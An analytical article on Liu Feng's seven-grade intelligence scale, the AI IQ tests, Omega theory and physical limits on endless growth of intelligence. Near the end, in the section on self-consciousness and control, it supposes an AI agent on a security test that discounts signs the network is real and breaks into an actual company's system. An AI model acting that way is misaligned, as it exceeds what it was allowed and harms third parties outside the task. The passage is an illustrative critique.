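# Liu Feng's intelligence grades and the idea that intelligence evolves towards omniscience

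## What are Liu Feng's intelligence grades, and how is a system placed on them?

Liu Feng's intelligence grades are a scale of seven classes, numbered 0 to 6, that ranks any system by what it can do with knowledge, including stones, washing machines, home computers and human beings. Liu, a Chinese researcher on the Internet and artificial intelligence (AI), published the scale in 2017 with two colleagues, Shi Yong and Liu Ying. The top class is for a system whose abilities grow towards infinity, which they compared to God. The same group developed the AI IQ, a test that scores search engines, voice assistants and people out of 100 on a common set of questions.

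Liu Feng holds a doctorate in computing from Beijing Jiaotong University, with a thesis on IQ tests for search engines, and wrote a book called *Internet Evolution Theory*. The grades come from a research centre for data science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Shi directed the centre and worked on data mining. Liu Ying taught at the Academy's university and studied e-commerce. Their paper appeared in *Annals of Data Science*, which Shi edited.

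The group wanted measurements that could inform the public dispute over whether AI might come to threaten humanity, as Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others had warned. In *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model*, Liu and Shi (2015) argued that an unsolved technical problem underlay the dispute, namely how to evaluate an AI system quantitatively. In *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Shi and Liu (2017) proposed repeating their test every year and plotting human and AI intelligence as two curves. They expected the human curve to rise slowly, and the data would show whether the AI curve crossed it or kept approaching it without ever crossing.

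### One description for machines and people

A test for both machines and people needs a description that fits both. Liu and colleagues built theirs, the standard intelligence model, from three older ideas. The first was John von Neumann's 1945 design for a computer, which has an arithmetic unit, a control unit, a memory, an input and an output. From it they took the requirement that an intelligent system exchange information with the world. The second came from David Wechsler, a psychologist known for his intelligence scales, who held that intelligence consists of several distinct abilities. They saw this as a point against the Turing test, which measures only whether a machine can pass for a person. The third was a scheme from knowledge management that runs from data through information and knowledge to wisdom, the ability to solve problems with what one knows.

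The resulting system has four abilities: knowledge input, output, mastery (storage) and creation. Von Neumann's machine lacks creation, so the authors added an "innovation generator", a component that derives new knowledge from existing knowledge and writes it back into memory. They also added an external knowledge base in the cloud, through which systems can share knowledge.

The AI IQ of a system is then a weighted sum of its test scores on the four abilities:

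Q = a·f(I) + b·f(O) + c·f(S) + d·f(C), where a + b + c + d = 100%

f(I) is the score for input, f(O) for output, f(S) for mastery and f(C) for creation. Each score runs from 0 to 100, so Q does too, and an AI IQ of 97 means 97 marks out of a possible 100. This scale has little in common with the IQ of psychology, in which 100 is the population average.

### The tests of 2014, 2016 and 2024

Liu first tried the method on seven search engines. In the slides for that test, *The Search Engine IQ Test based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithm*, Liu (2014) gave the Chinese engine So 25 points and Google 21, and attributed Google's lower score to its lack of a tool for recognising images.

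A larger test followed the same year. Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, split the four abilities into 15 subtests and had 20 psychologists weight them by the Delphi method, a structured poll of experts. Input and output received 10% each, mastery 20% and creation 60%. Fifty search engines from 25 countries and regions took the test, along with 150 people, 50 each at the ages of 6, 12 and 18. Mastery questions included the number of human chromosomes and 25 times 4. Creation tasks included telling a story with a rainbow, a panda and a hunter in it, and picking the odd one out of snake, tree, tiger, dog and rabbit. An engine earned marks only if its first result contained the right answer within three minutes.

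Google now led the engines with 26.5 points, ahead of Baidu and So with 23.5 each. The six-year-olds scored 55.5, the twelve-year-olds 84.5 and the eighteen-year-olds 97. The six-year-olds outscored Google only because of creation, on which they earned 30 points and every engine scored zero. On input, output and mastery together, they earned 25.5 points and Google 26.5.

That zero is weaker evidence of a lack of creativity than it looks, because only one of the five creation subtests, storytelling, requires anything new. The other four are reasoning puzzles, such as naming the weather when most people in the street are holding umbrellas. A 2014 search engine that failed them could not solve riddles typed into a search box, which is different from lacking creativity. The creation subtests still made up 60% of the total score.

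The human scores are also somewhat suspect. Every age group's score on every subtest is a multiple of 25, which is what one person answering four questions would get but is very unlikely as an average for fifty people. The other 2015 paper, *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ*, mentions "three human subjects", whereas this one reports 150 people.

For 2016, Liu and colleagues reported a large jump in scores: Google reached 47.28, the Chinese assistant Duer 37.2, Baidu 32.92, Bing 31.98 and Apple's Siri 23.94. All were still below the six-year-olds, whose score was carried over from 2014. Liu, Shi and Liu (2017) then revised the scale in *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods*, adding subtests including recognising emotions, telling friends from enemies and disguising one's intentions.

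The results were very different by 2024. *Flight Model* (2024), a preprint that continues the same line of research, covers 23 "agents", including nine people, a stone and an iron block. The researchers drew 48 questions at random from a bank of 320. Three adults averaged 94.75. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 89.75, just above three middle-school students at 88.67. Google's Gemini scored 84.25, Baidu's ERNIE Bot 81.5 and three primary-school pupils 70.17. Scores were much lower for Google's search engine (25.25), Siri (19.5), a tape recorder (10.5) and a calculator (8).

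With three people per group and 48 questions, the five-point gap between the adults and GPT-4 amounts to two or three answers, which is too few to rank them. The scale also lists 17 sub-abilities, while the number of questions fits 16. But the gap between the language models and the older products is far too wide for these problems to explain.

The scores from the three rounds can't be combined into the growth curve that Liu's group wanted, because the weight on creation fell from 60% to 42% and the subtests changed. Google's score fell from 47.28 in 2016 to 25.25 in 2024, but this doesn't show that the search engine lost nearly half its intelligence.

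### The seven grades

The grades depend mainly on which abilities a system has, whereas the AI IQ measures how much of each ability it has. Liu and colleagues derived the grades from yes-or-no questions. Can the system exchange information with a human tester? Does it have an internal store of knowledge? Can that store grow? Can the system share the store with other systems? Can it produce new knowledge on its own initiative and share that too?

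| Grade | Condition | The authors' examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | f(I) > 0 and f(O) = 0, or f(I) = 0 and f(O) > 0 | None; "exist only in theory" |
| 1 | f(I) = 0 and f(O) = 0 | Stones, wooden sticks, drops of water |
| 2 | f(I) > 0, f(O) > 0, f(S) > 0 and fixed, f(C) = 0; no sharing of knowledge | Washing machines, refrigerators, smart televisions |
| 3 | As grade 2, but f(S) increases with time | Home computers, mobile phones |
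| 4 | As grade 3, and other systems can share the knowledge | Cloud robots, Google Brain, Baidu Brain |
| 5 | As grade 4, but f(C) > 0 | Human beings |
| 6 | f(I), f(O), f(S) and f(C) all approach infinity | God, "supernatural beings" |

The grades in the table are relative to the tester. The paper acknowledges that a stone may store knowledge and exchange it with other stones. But it exchanges nothing with a human tester, who has to treat it as a black box, so it is placed in grade one.

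The examples blur the line between grades three and four. Liu Feng and his co-authors put home computers and phones in grade three because, they say, these devices receive upgrades from a USB stick or a CD. A grade-four system receives them through a network, like the robots in RoboEarth, an EU-funded project that let robots share what they had learned. A phone that downloads its updates and synchronises its files therefore seems to belong in grade four.

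Grade zero is for combinations of the conditions that, according to Liu and colleagues, no real system shows. Such a system might take information in and give none out, or the reverse, or it might create knowledge while its own store stays fixed. They called these cases theoretical, or "trivial", but it is doubtful that none exist, since a radio beacon that transmits one signal and receives nothing looks like an example. The number is also misleading, because a grade-zero system has at least one ability, while a stone, at grade one, has none. Liu and Shi's 2015 classification avoided this problem by giving stones type 0 and the odd combinations type 9, but it stopped at humans and had nothing corresponding to grade six.

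### AlphaGo at grade three

Liu Feng and his co-authors applied the grades to AlphaGo, the program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. They reasoned that AlphaGo reaches at least grade two because it plays against people and has a large store of data, and grade three because its developers kept improving it through training. They placed it no higher, which put it in the same grade as a home computer and two grades below humans.

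They refused the program grade four because Google had not let it accept challenges online and was still developing it confidentially. Those reasons concern Google's policy, but the condition in the table is whether a system can share its knowledge with others. A trained network is a file that its owner can copy to any number of machines.

The authors deny AlphaGo grade five because they do not consider it creative. They argue that it learned from data under a training strategy designed by people, and calculated its moves by rules that people had set. In their view, the fact that its games had never been played before does not prove creativity. A program could multiply two random numbers, write down the product and repeat this 361 times (a Go board has 361 points), and the list would also be new, but no one would call the program creative.

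The comparison leaves out that AlphaGo's new moves were interesting because they won games against a player most experts had expected to win. A list of random products serves no purpose. Feldman (2017), in *Study Ranks Google as Most Intelligent AI*, made the related complaint that human players also learn from other humans and choose their moves in response to an opponent's. He suspected that the study reserved the word "creativity" for people, and pointed out that AlphaGo's own trainers could not predict its strategies.

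Liu and colleagues wrote that it would be "more defensible" to credit AlphaGo with innovation if, without human help, it could obtain Go data, program itself, and simulate games to gain experience that changed its training model. DeepMind came close to meeting these conditions in October 2017. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, knew only the rules and learned solely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

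AlphaGo Zero generated its own data and changed its play through simulated games, but it did not program itself, since engineers wrote the learning algorithm and picked the game. It therefore met all but one clause of the authors' test. How much weight that clause deserves is a matter of judgement, but it is hard to see why it should be decisive, because human players do not write their own learning algorithms either.

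### Why the score does not fix the grade

Liu and colleagues present the grade K as a function of the AI IQ, K = χ(Q). A function gives one output for each input, so two systems with the same Q would have to share a grade. They need not. Take equal weights of 25% and write the scores in the order input, output, mastery, creation:

- (80, 80, 80, 0) gives Q = 20 + 20 + 20 + 0 = 60
- (60, 60, 60, 60) gives Q = 15 + 15 + 15 + 15 = 60

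Suppose both systems have a growing store of knowledge that others can share. The first has no ability to create and falls in grade four, while the second has some and falls in grade five. No function χ can map the number 60 to both grades.

Changing the weights does not help. Under the 2014 weights, a system with full marks on everything but creation scores Q = 40, and so does a system that scores 40 on all four abilities. A single test also cannot separate grades two to four, because they differ in whether a store grows over time and whether others can access it, and Q measures neither. Defining the grade directly from the four abilities and their behaviour over time, as the table does, solves both problems. But grade and AI IQ then become separate measures, and a high score on one no longer guarantees anything about the other.

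Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that a system with a low test score can still be a candidate for a high grade. With the 2014 weights, a system without any creation can score at most 40 points, but Google scored 47.28 in 2016. The 2016 test must have marked answers more finely, because no combination of the 2014 marks adds up to 47.28, but Liu and colleagues describe both rounds as using one scale. If the weights were the same, at least 7.28 of Google's points came from creation. Its f(C) was then above zero, which rules out grades two, three and four. Read literally, the table would therefore make Google a candidate for grade five, the grade that the paper illustrates with humanity, even though Google scored below a six-year-old.

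"Creation" has two conflicting meanings in this system. On the test, it means solving a few puzzles, and any score above zero is enough. In the verdict on AlphaGo, it means originality that does not come from human design. The test's standard is so low that GPT-4 met it easily in 2024. GPT-4 scored 89.75 out of 100, and since creation makes up 42% of the total, at least 31.75 of its points had to come from that category. It is unclear whether even people meet the standard applied to AlphaGo.

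### AI systems of late 2026

A mathematical proof is a better test case than a riddle, because it is either correct or not. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast way to do it is likely to exist. Scott Aaronson, in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), reported that the proof comes with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. He also reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

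*A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ* gives the most precise definition of creation in Liu's work. It defines innovation as an operation on what a system already knows that produces an item of genuine knowledge found neither in the system's own store nor in the store that all intelligent systems share. The proof meets this definition because it is correct and specialists did not have it before. The comparison with random multiplication does not apply here, since the proof settles a question that people had been trying to answer for years.

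Liu and colleagues' written description of grade five requires more than f(C) > 0. The system should also recognise the value of its innovation to humans and be able to apply the results to human development. The Unique Games proof is weaker evidence that the system meets these requirements. Mathematicians had established the conjecture's importance long before any AI worked on it, so a proof does not show that the system could have recognised that the problem was worth solving. Still, a graduate student who proves a theorem that a supervisor suggested would count as grade five without argument, and it seems fair to apply the same rule to machines.

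The remaining requirement is that the system's store of knowledge grow. Whether it does depends on whether the system is taken to be the language model alone or an agent built on it. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how AI agents learn, describes the model as "stateless", meaning that it has only what the caller puts back into its prompt, and memory comes from the software around it. Such a model creates knowledge while its own store stays fixed, which is one of the combinations that were said not to exist in reality and assigned to grade zero. An agent, by contrast, joins the model to tools and a memory, so it can save what it finds, build on it later and pass it to other agents.

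The agent is the better unit to grade, and it belongs in grade five. Liu Feng and coauthors credited AlphaGo with a growing store because its developers kept retraining it, and home computers because people install upgrades. By that standard, even a bare model has a growing store once its maker trains a successor. The grade-zero result then applies only to a single frozen version, considered without anything people connect to it.

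## How did the top grade become a forecast about superintelligence and the universe?

Grade six is the only class above people and the AI agents of 2026. Liu and colleagues gave it a single paragraph in 2017, describing a system that keeps creating new knowledge while its abilities to take in, put out and master knowledge also grow towards infinity. They compared it to the Christian God, who knows everything and can do anything. They wrote that as long as people or other intelligent systems keep creating and accumulating knowledge, it is "conceivable" that these systems will become "omniscient and almighty" too, "given sufficient time". The God of Western cultures and the "supernatural beings" of Eastern ones could then, in their view, count as the endpoints of evolution in the distant future.

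This claim is cautious because it gives no date, depends on the growth continuing, and leaves open whether people, machines or both would get there. It also describes a direction of growth. A quantity that approaches infinity is still finite at every moment, although it eventually passes any given limit.

The same paper's plan to plot AI against human intelligence allowed for two nearer futures: AI could pass the human level, or it could come ever closer without passing it. In the second case, machines could reach the omniscience of grade six only if people did too. The 2024 scores don't show which future is more likely, because adults scored so close to full marks that a machine could beat them by only about five points.

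### The Internet brain

Liu's other research suggested a system that might grow this way. From 2008 he developed the Internet brain, a model in which the Internet evolves from a mesh of connected machines into something built like a brain. Cloud computing is its central nervous system, networked sensors are its sensory nerves, and the industrial Internet, which runs factory machines, is its motor nerves. AI serves as its reflex arcs, and social networks connect people much as neurons connect.

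Answering questions from the public in 2018, Liu said that this brain has two centres of intelligence, one based on AI and one on social networks. He put the AI at the level of a child of five or six. He thought the combined intelligence of people on a social network would be too high for any IQ test to measure.

A website for software developers published a condensed forecast for 2019, 21CTO's *Can the Internet Brain Spark a New Superintelligence?*, which reduces the model to a formula:

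ΩSI = HI + MI + CI

ΩSI stands for "Ω superintelligence", HI for the collective intelligence of people, MI for machine intelligence and CI for cloud intelligence. People form the right half of the brain, and machines and the cloud form the left. In the forecast, this superintelligence's intellectual capacity keeps rising, the number of people, devices and natural things connected to it grows exponentially, and it spreads beyond Earth until a single brain spans the cosmos.

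In 2017 the endpoint applied to "intelligent systems" in general. The 2019 version applies it to one system, a network that includes humanity and grows by connecting more things. But it drops the four abilities and the test, which leaves no way to check the forecast. The formula adds its terms without giving them units. An AI model running in a data centre seems to count under both MI and CI, and a sum cannot show whether connecting people and machines makes them cleverer or hinders them.

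The evidence that the merger would happen in 2019 is also weak. 21CTO lists "brains" launched by Google, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies. These were separate commercial projects, several built by competitors, and the shared name doesn't show that they were joining into one system.

The forecast credits the letter Ω to a "philosopher and biologist" called De Rijk. This is probably a mistranslation of Dé Rìjìn (德日进), the Chinese name of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French priest and palaeontologist who wrote about a final "Omega Point" of evolution. According to the condensed text, De Rijk proposed the name for a superintelligence based on the Internet brain. Teilhard died in 1955, so he can't have done that, and the original text more likely borrowed the letter from him. Liu, Lv Benfu and Liu Ying later noted in *From Observer to Agent* (2024) that their use of Ω resembles a concept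 of Teilhard's.

### Three laws of intelligence

In 2020 Liu and Shi went back to the four abilities and published three laws of intelligence in *Annals of Data Science*. They now used the word "agent" for any system.

- **The M law** restates the standard intelligence model and lets each of the four abilities lie anywhere between zero and infinity.
- **The Ω law** states that every agent evolves, directly or indirectly, towards omniscience and omnipotence.
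- **The A law** concerns what exists for an agent. For an agent with no abilities, the universe contains no knowledge and in effect does not exist. For any other agent, it contains an infinite amount of knowledge still to be mastered.

The M law gives every agent two extreme states. At the α point, all its abilities are zero. At the Ω point, it is omniscient and omnipotent. Liu and Shi reasoned that something must drive agents towards these states, and they proposed two forces, α gravity and Ω gravity. With the abilities in the order input, output, storage, creation, their diagram reads:

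(0, 0, 0, 0) ← (I, O, S, C) → (∞, ∞, ∞, 0)

The zero on the right is the ability to create, which in grade six had grown towards infinity along with the other abilities. Liu and Shi argued that a system with infinite mastery of knowledge has nothing left to create, because anything new would be something it had not known. They also argued that such a system has no outside, so its input and output must take place within it, and only one such system can exist. The 2017 paper, by contrast, used the plural "supernatural beings".

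The Ω point is also a state that an agent can reach, whereas grade six was defined by growth that never finishes. Liu and Shi based their forecast on a comparison of four animals. They admitted that they had no precise statistics and relied on common sense:

- Sharks have hardly changed in their ability to process knowledge over hundreds of millions of years.
- Pandas are close to extinction, so the ability of the species as a whole is shrinking.
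- Dinosaurs died out and so reached the α point.
- Humans have gained knowledge since they acquired language, which Liu and Shi put at 200,000 years ago, and have gained it fastest in the last few centuries.

From the human trend, Liu and Shi concluded that, barring major disasters, the population that humans represent will reach the Ω point as time approaches infinity. In 2017 this outcome had been described as "conceivable" in the distant future. They now presented it as a law of nature, but without a finite date. They acknowledged that they did not know how either force works, and proposed to look for both with biochemical experiments, AI tests and computer simulations.

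The laws give machines a smaller role than the 2017 paper did. Liu and Shi divided agents into "agents of life", which Ω gravity drives directly, and "agents of engineering", such as robots and AI programs, which it drives only through the living things that build and use them. The role of engineering agents is to help living agents move towards the Ω point. Liu and Shi define an agent as conscious only if the two forces drive it directly and it can perceive their effects.

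### When decline became as likely as ascent

The fifth ability, control, came with the Standard Agent Model. In *Flight Model*, Liu's group defined it as the ability to coordinate the other four in pursuit of a goal, by choosing which to use, adjusting their strength and dividing up the work. The group also replaced "knowledge" with "information" and chose the bit as its unit. An agent a is then:

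a = (Con; {In, Out, St, Cr})

All five abilities are zero at the α point and infinite at the Ω point. Creation is therefore infinite again, which brings back the difficulty that had led Liu and Shi to set it to zero.

The larger change concerns the direction of evolution. Under the Ω law of 2020, agents headed upwards by default. α gravity slowed them down, and turned them back only if it remained the stronger force. The new rule has no default:

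| Forces on the agent | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| α gravity is stronger | It moves towards the α point |
| Ω gravity is stronger | It moves towards the Ω point |
| The two are equal | It stays where it is |

The group took the idea from aircraft, which fly under gravity and lift between the horizon and the Kármán line, the conventional edge of space. An aircraft can climb, cruise or crash. Omniscience is now only one possible outcome for intelligence. No one can use the rule to predict which outcome will occur, because no one has measured the corresponding forces on intelligence.

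Liu's group later defined intelligence as an agent's ability to evolve towards *either* point by using its five abilities under the influence of the two forces. This is very different from the earlier work, in which intelligence was something a system could have more or less of. Under the new definition, a species that uses its abilities on the way to extinction shows intelligence, just as a species that is learning does.

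The later papers replace the seven grades with three types of agent. Stones and dead organisms are "absolute zero agents", God is an omniscient and omnipotent agent, and everything in between, including a calculator, a dog, GPT-4 and a human adult, is a "finite agent". This removes the boundary between grades four and five, which was central to the verdict on AlphaGo. The later papers also set a stone's abilities to zero, without the earlier caution about what stones might exchange with one another.

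### The universe as an agent

Omega Theory extends the model to everything there is. In *From Observer to Agent*, Liu and his co-authors drew three conclusions about the universe:

- If any agent reaches the Ω point, it expands to fill the whole universe, which then becomes a single omniscient and omnipotent agent.
- If every agent falls to the α point, the universe becomes absolute nothingness and ceases to exist.
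- If the universe contains at least one finite agent, the universe itself is a finite agent.

Liu, Lv and Liu (2025) spelled out in *Agent* that the universe is currently in the third of these conditions, because people and AI systems are finite agents. They dated this extension of the theory to 2024, but the three laws of 2020 already treated the universe as an agent that could be in any of the same three conditions.

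The newer part is the physics, in which the two gravities have become effects of two fields that fill all of space. In this theory, the universe's direction depends on the difference between the potentials of the Ω field and the α field, added up over every location. If the total is positive, the universe is moving towards the Ω point, and if it is negative, towards the α point. Liu and his co-authors suggested that the four known forces of physics, natural selection and the "invisible hand" of economics may all be special cases of the two gravities, but they marked this link with a question mark in their diagram.

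The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the history of the universe. Liu and colleagues classify atoms, stars, galaxies and black holes as absolute zero agents. They also accept that the universe began to expand about 13.8 billion years ago. For a long time after that, as far as anyone knows, it contained matter but nothing alive. Every agent in it was then at the α point, so by their rule there should have been no universe. They could reply that it did not exist *for* anyone, which is roughly what the A law says, but in the 2024 text they make the stronger claim that the universe itself would cease to exist.

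Liu's group also uses the theory to explain why physics has three major theories that fit together badly. In their account, classical mechanics assumes an omniscient observer, like the demon imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows the state of every particle and can calculate the whole future. Relativity limits this observer, because no information travels faster than light. The observer in quantum mechanics is a finite agent that disturbs what it measures and faces uncertainty. They argue that if the quantum observer became intelligent enough, quantum phenomena would turn into relativistic ones and then into classical ones.

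They tested the idea in a thought experiment called "Experimental Universe 1". It contains an observer with adjustable intelligence, the Earth, a spaceship at rest and another accelerating and flying at half the speed of light. Each ship carries a version of Schrödinger's cat, whose survival in a sealed box depends on a quantum event. As the researchers lower the observer's intelligence, the results of classical mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics appear in turn. If they raise it to omnipotence, the observer can rewrite the laws of physics.

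This thought experiment only repeats its designers' assumptions, because they had already assigned a theory to each level of intelligence. It doesn't expose a contradiction or draw out a new consequence. The assignment for relativity is also doubtful. Muons, which are unstable particles, last longer when they move at close to the speed of light than when they are at rest, and a simple detector can record the difference. The effect depends on the muons' speed relative to the detector, not on the detector's intelligence.

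Liu and his co-authors judged their own theory against 18 features that scientists expect of a universal theory. They concluded that it provisionally has 11, could acquire four more and does not address the other three. *Agent* lists a better mathematical basis and physical experiments as work still to be done. The paper also gives the theory a slogan, "It from Agent", in reply to the physicist John Wheeler's "It from Bit". Wheeler's phrase expressed the idea that information is the basic material of the universe.

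### Self-consciousness and control in AI

Liu's conclusions about AI are much more modest. *Flight Model* equates artificial general intelligence with the four abilities other than control, working together to solve complex problems. By that standard, large language models had already reached general intelligence in 2024, though the group said they lacked self-consciousness.

The argument rests on treating consciousness as control over one's own abilities. An eagle controls itself, so it has self-consciousness. People control a robot, so it has what the group calls "other-consciousness". A hunting dog is controlled partly by itself and partly by its owner, so its consciousness is mixed. A falling leaf has no consciousness. To count as self-conscious, an agent must have information about itself and be able to control itself, and its drive to do both must come directly from α gravity and Ω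 gravity.

The third condition decides whether an agent counts as self-conscious. No instrument can detect the two forces, so the researchers infer their presence from how the agent came into being. An adult passes because people grow and learn naturally. Apple's Siri fails because engineers designed its self-description and its controls. Siri would fail whatever it did, so the condition is more a rule that artificial things lack self-consciousness than a test for it.

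A stricter version of the test looks inside the system. The group wrote a small program called Angry Elf, which displays whatever users type until, after a random number of entries, it says it is angry and refuses to show any more. The researchers found the instructions for this apparent show of will in the code and deleted them, and the program went back to normal. The example gives good reason not to judge a machine by what it says about its feelings.

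They proposed testing large models by deleting the code and data behind a model's self-information and control, then seeing whether the model could rebuild them by itself. If it could not, they would take this as evidence that its drive came from human designers. But a person who lost the corresponding parts of the brain might not regrow them either, and no one would conclude that the person had never been self-conscious.

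Liu's group also concluded that control "remains in human hands". Liu had told his audience much the same in 2018. He said that programmers and scientists are still in charge when two machines share knowledge, and that fears of machine consciousness are groundless because there is no scientific path to it. In *Agent*, Liu and colleagues classify AI systems as finite agents "whose control function is controlled by humans".

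This is doubtful as a general rule. Suppose a developer tells an AI agent to break into a simulated company network as a security test, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the Internet. The agent sees signs that the network is real, discounts them and breaks into an actual company's system. It hides nothing and is only pursuing its task.

Part of Liu's account would still hold in such a case. A person set the task, so the agent's drive still comes from human designers, and nothing in the example requires self-consciousness. The developer may also still be able to shut the agent down. But the developer never intended the agent to enter that system, and did not control how it pursued its goal. Liu represents one agent's control over another on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete control. The developer's control in this example would be below 1.

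## Would intelligence that keeps growing become omniscient and omnipotent?

Liu and colleagues gave their 2017 argument for the endpoint in two sentences. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Intelligent systems, human or otherwise, keep creating and accumulating knowledge.
2. They have enough time to go on doing so.
3. Their abilities to take in, put out, master and create knowledge therefore approach infinity.
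4. They therefore become omniscient and almighty.

The first two steps are claims about the world, and the other two are supposed to follow from them. Neither follows as stated, and there are physical reasons to doubt that the growth can continue for long enough.

### Growth with and without a ceiling

Suppose a system's knowledge after t years is 100(1 − 2^−t). It has 50 units after one year, 75 after two and 99.9 after ten. Its knowledge rises forever but never reaches 100. Suppose another system's knowledge is the natural logarithm of 1 + t. It has only 2.4 units after ten years, but it eventually passes every finite limit, reaching 100 after about 2.7 × 10^43 years.

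Both systems keep accumulating knowledge and have unlimited time, but only the logarithmic one grows towards infinity. Which kind of curve a system is on cannot be inferred from its past growth, and in this example the system with the ceiling stays ahead for far longer than the present age of the universe. Liu's main evidence, the rapid growth of human knowledge in recent centuries, is compatible with a ceiling because many processes speed up before they level off.

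No one could ever observe that a system belongs in grade six, because its intelligence would be finite at every date even if it grew without limit. Any record of its growth so far would also fit a curve that flattens later. The 2017 test makes grade six even harder to identify, because its scores stop at 100 when they are supposed to approach infinity.

Liu's group removed that cap in *Flight Model* by measuring abilities in bits per unit of time. But a store of knowledge can keep growing even if the rate at which it gains knowledge doesn't. For example, a library that always buys one book a year will eventually own more than a million books.

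### Infinite knowledge can be incomplete

Someone could know infinitely many things without being omniscient, because omniscience requires knowing everything. For example, someone who knew every truth about even numbers might know nothing about odd numbers.

Thinking alone may also be unable to supply some of the missing knowledge. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, a *Wired* article against the idea of superhuman AI, Kevin Kelly (2017) used the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Liu's model includes an ability to take in information, so it does not reduce knowledge to thinking, but experiments still need equipment, energy and time.

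Unlimited output would not necessarily make an agent omnipotent either. In *Flight Model*, output is the amount of change that an agent can cause in its surroundings, measured in bits. For example, a lighthouse that flashed forever would cause an unlimited number of changes, but it could not move a ship.

Control looks closer to omnipotence, because it is supposed to serve "any given goal". The formula that Liu's group gives for it, however, is just a weighted sum:

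K = α·In + β·Out + γ·St + δ·Cr

As long as the weight γ is above zero, this formula would assign infinite control to a system with infinite storage and no other ability, such as an endless hard disk with no way to read from it or write to it.

### What physics allows

Every store of knowledge is a physical object, and there is a limit to how much one can hold. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, gives the maximum for a sphere of radius R containing energy E:

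number of bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out what a computer of that size could do. A quantum system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, it would perform 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd estimated its memory at 2.13 × 10^31 bits, far below the Bekenstein bound. Such a computer would be a plasma at roughly a billion degrees. A computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could store about 10^25 bits and perform about 10^40 operations per second.

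According to *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, Lloyd also calculated that the universe can store 10^90 bits and could have performed at most 10^120 operations since it began.

These limits rise with energy and size, so a system's storage could still grow without limit if it could gather matter forever. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated how much it could gather if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. They assumed a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space. A horizon then surrounds every observer, and galaxies beyond it recede faster than light and are permanently out of reach.

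In their calculation, self-copying machines spread outwards at close to the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and send it back. Most of the matter is too far away, and the expansion of the universe weakens the radiation on the way. Only 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon arrives, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The horizon also gives off faint radiation, which sets a minimum temperature for the computer, and processing a bit at that temperature takes a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the energy that arrives by this minimum gives at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. That is only about 400 doublings, so computing power that doubled every 18 months would reach the limit within about 600 years.

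### Dyson's case for endless thought

The physicist Freeman Dyson had reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Time without end* (1979), where he asked whether life could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy, in a universe that expands forever and keeps cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on particular molecules, so life could move into other materials, perhaps a cloud of charged dust. He also assumed that a creature copied at half the temperature would live the same life at half the speed. It would use a quarter of the power, and so half the energy for each thought.

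Cooling alone is not enough, because a cold body sheds its waste heat very slowly. Dyson's creatures therefore hibernate for longer and longer periods and go on radiating heat while they sleep. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, put the result in a simple form. Let the temperature fall as t^−p, and let the share of time spent awake fall in proportion to it. The number of thoughts then grows as the integral of t^−2p, and the energy used as the integral of t^−3p. If p is above 1/3 and no higher than 1/2, thought is unlimited and energy is not. With p = 0.4, counting from t = 1 in arbitrary units:

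| Time t | Thoughts so far, 5(t^0.2 − 1) | Energy used, 5(1 − t^−0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 10^10 | 495 | 4.95 |
| 10^15 | 4,995 | 4.995 |

The scheme fails if there is a cosmological constant, because the creatures cannot cool below the temperature of the cosmological horizon. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), an overview of this debate, cites Dyson himself as saying that the accelerating expansion of the universe rules it out.

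Krauss and Starkman argued that the scheme fails in any universe that expands forever. A civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite. Eventually it must erase old information to record anything new, and erasing uses energy. The alarm clock that ends each hibernation also needs energy, and given enough time it will fail during a hibernation. According to *The Beginning and the End*, Dyson replied that his core argument survives if life is analogue rather than digital. Krauss and Starkman had allowed that a creature might keep cooling if its body grew with the universe, as a dust cloud perhaps could, but they expected other difficulties.

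The disagreement therefore depends partly on cosmology and partly on what a mind is:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Dyson: endless thought on finite energy | The universe expands forever and cools towards absolute zero; matter is stable; minds can change their material and slow down |
| Krauss and Starkman: at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits | The expansion accelerates forever under a cosmological constant |
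| Krauss and Starkman: only finite thought, even without acceleration | The universe expands forever; thinking is computation in a finite memory; no one can use exotic gravity, such as making new universes, to get round the limits |

Even if Dyson is right, his creature would not reach Liu's endpoint of omniscience and omnipotence. It has a fixed complexity and thinks more and more slowly. *Flight Model* measures input, output and creation in bits per unit of time, so all three would fall towards zero. The creature would therefore move towards the α point, even though it would have infinitely many thoughts along the way.

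### What logic allows

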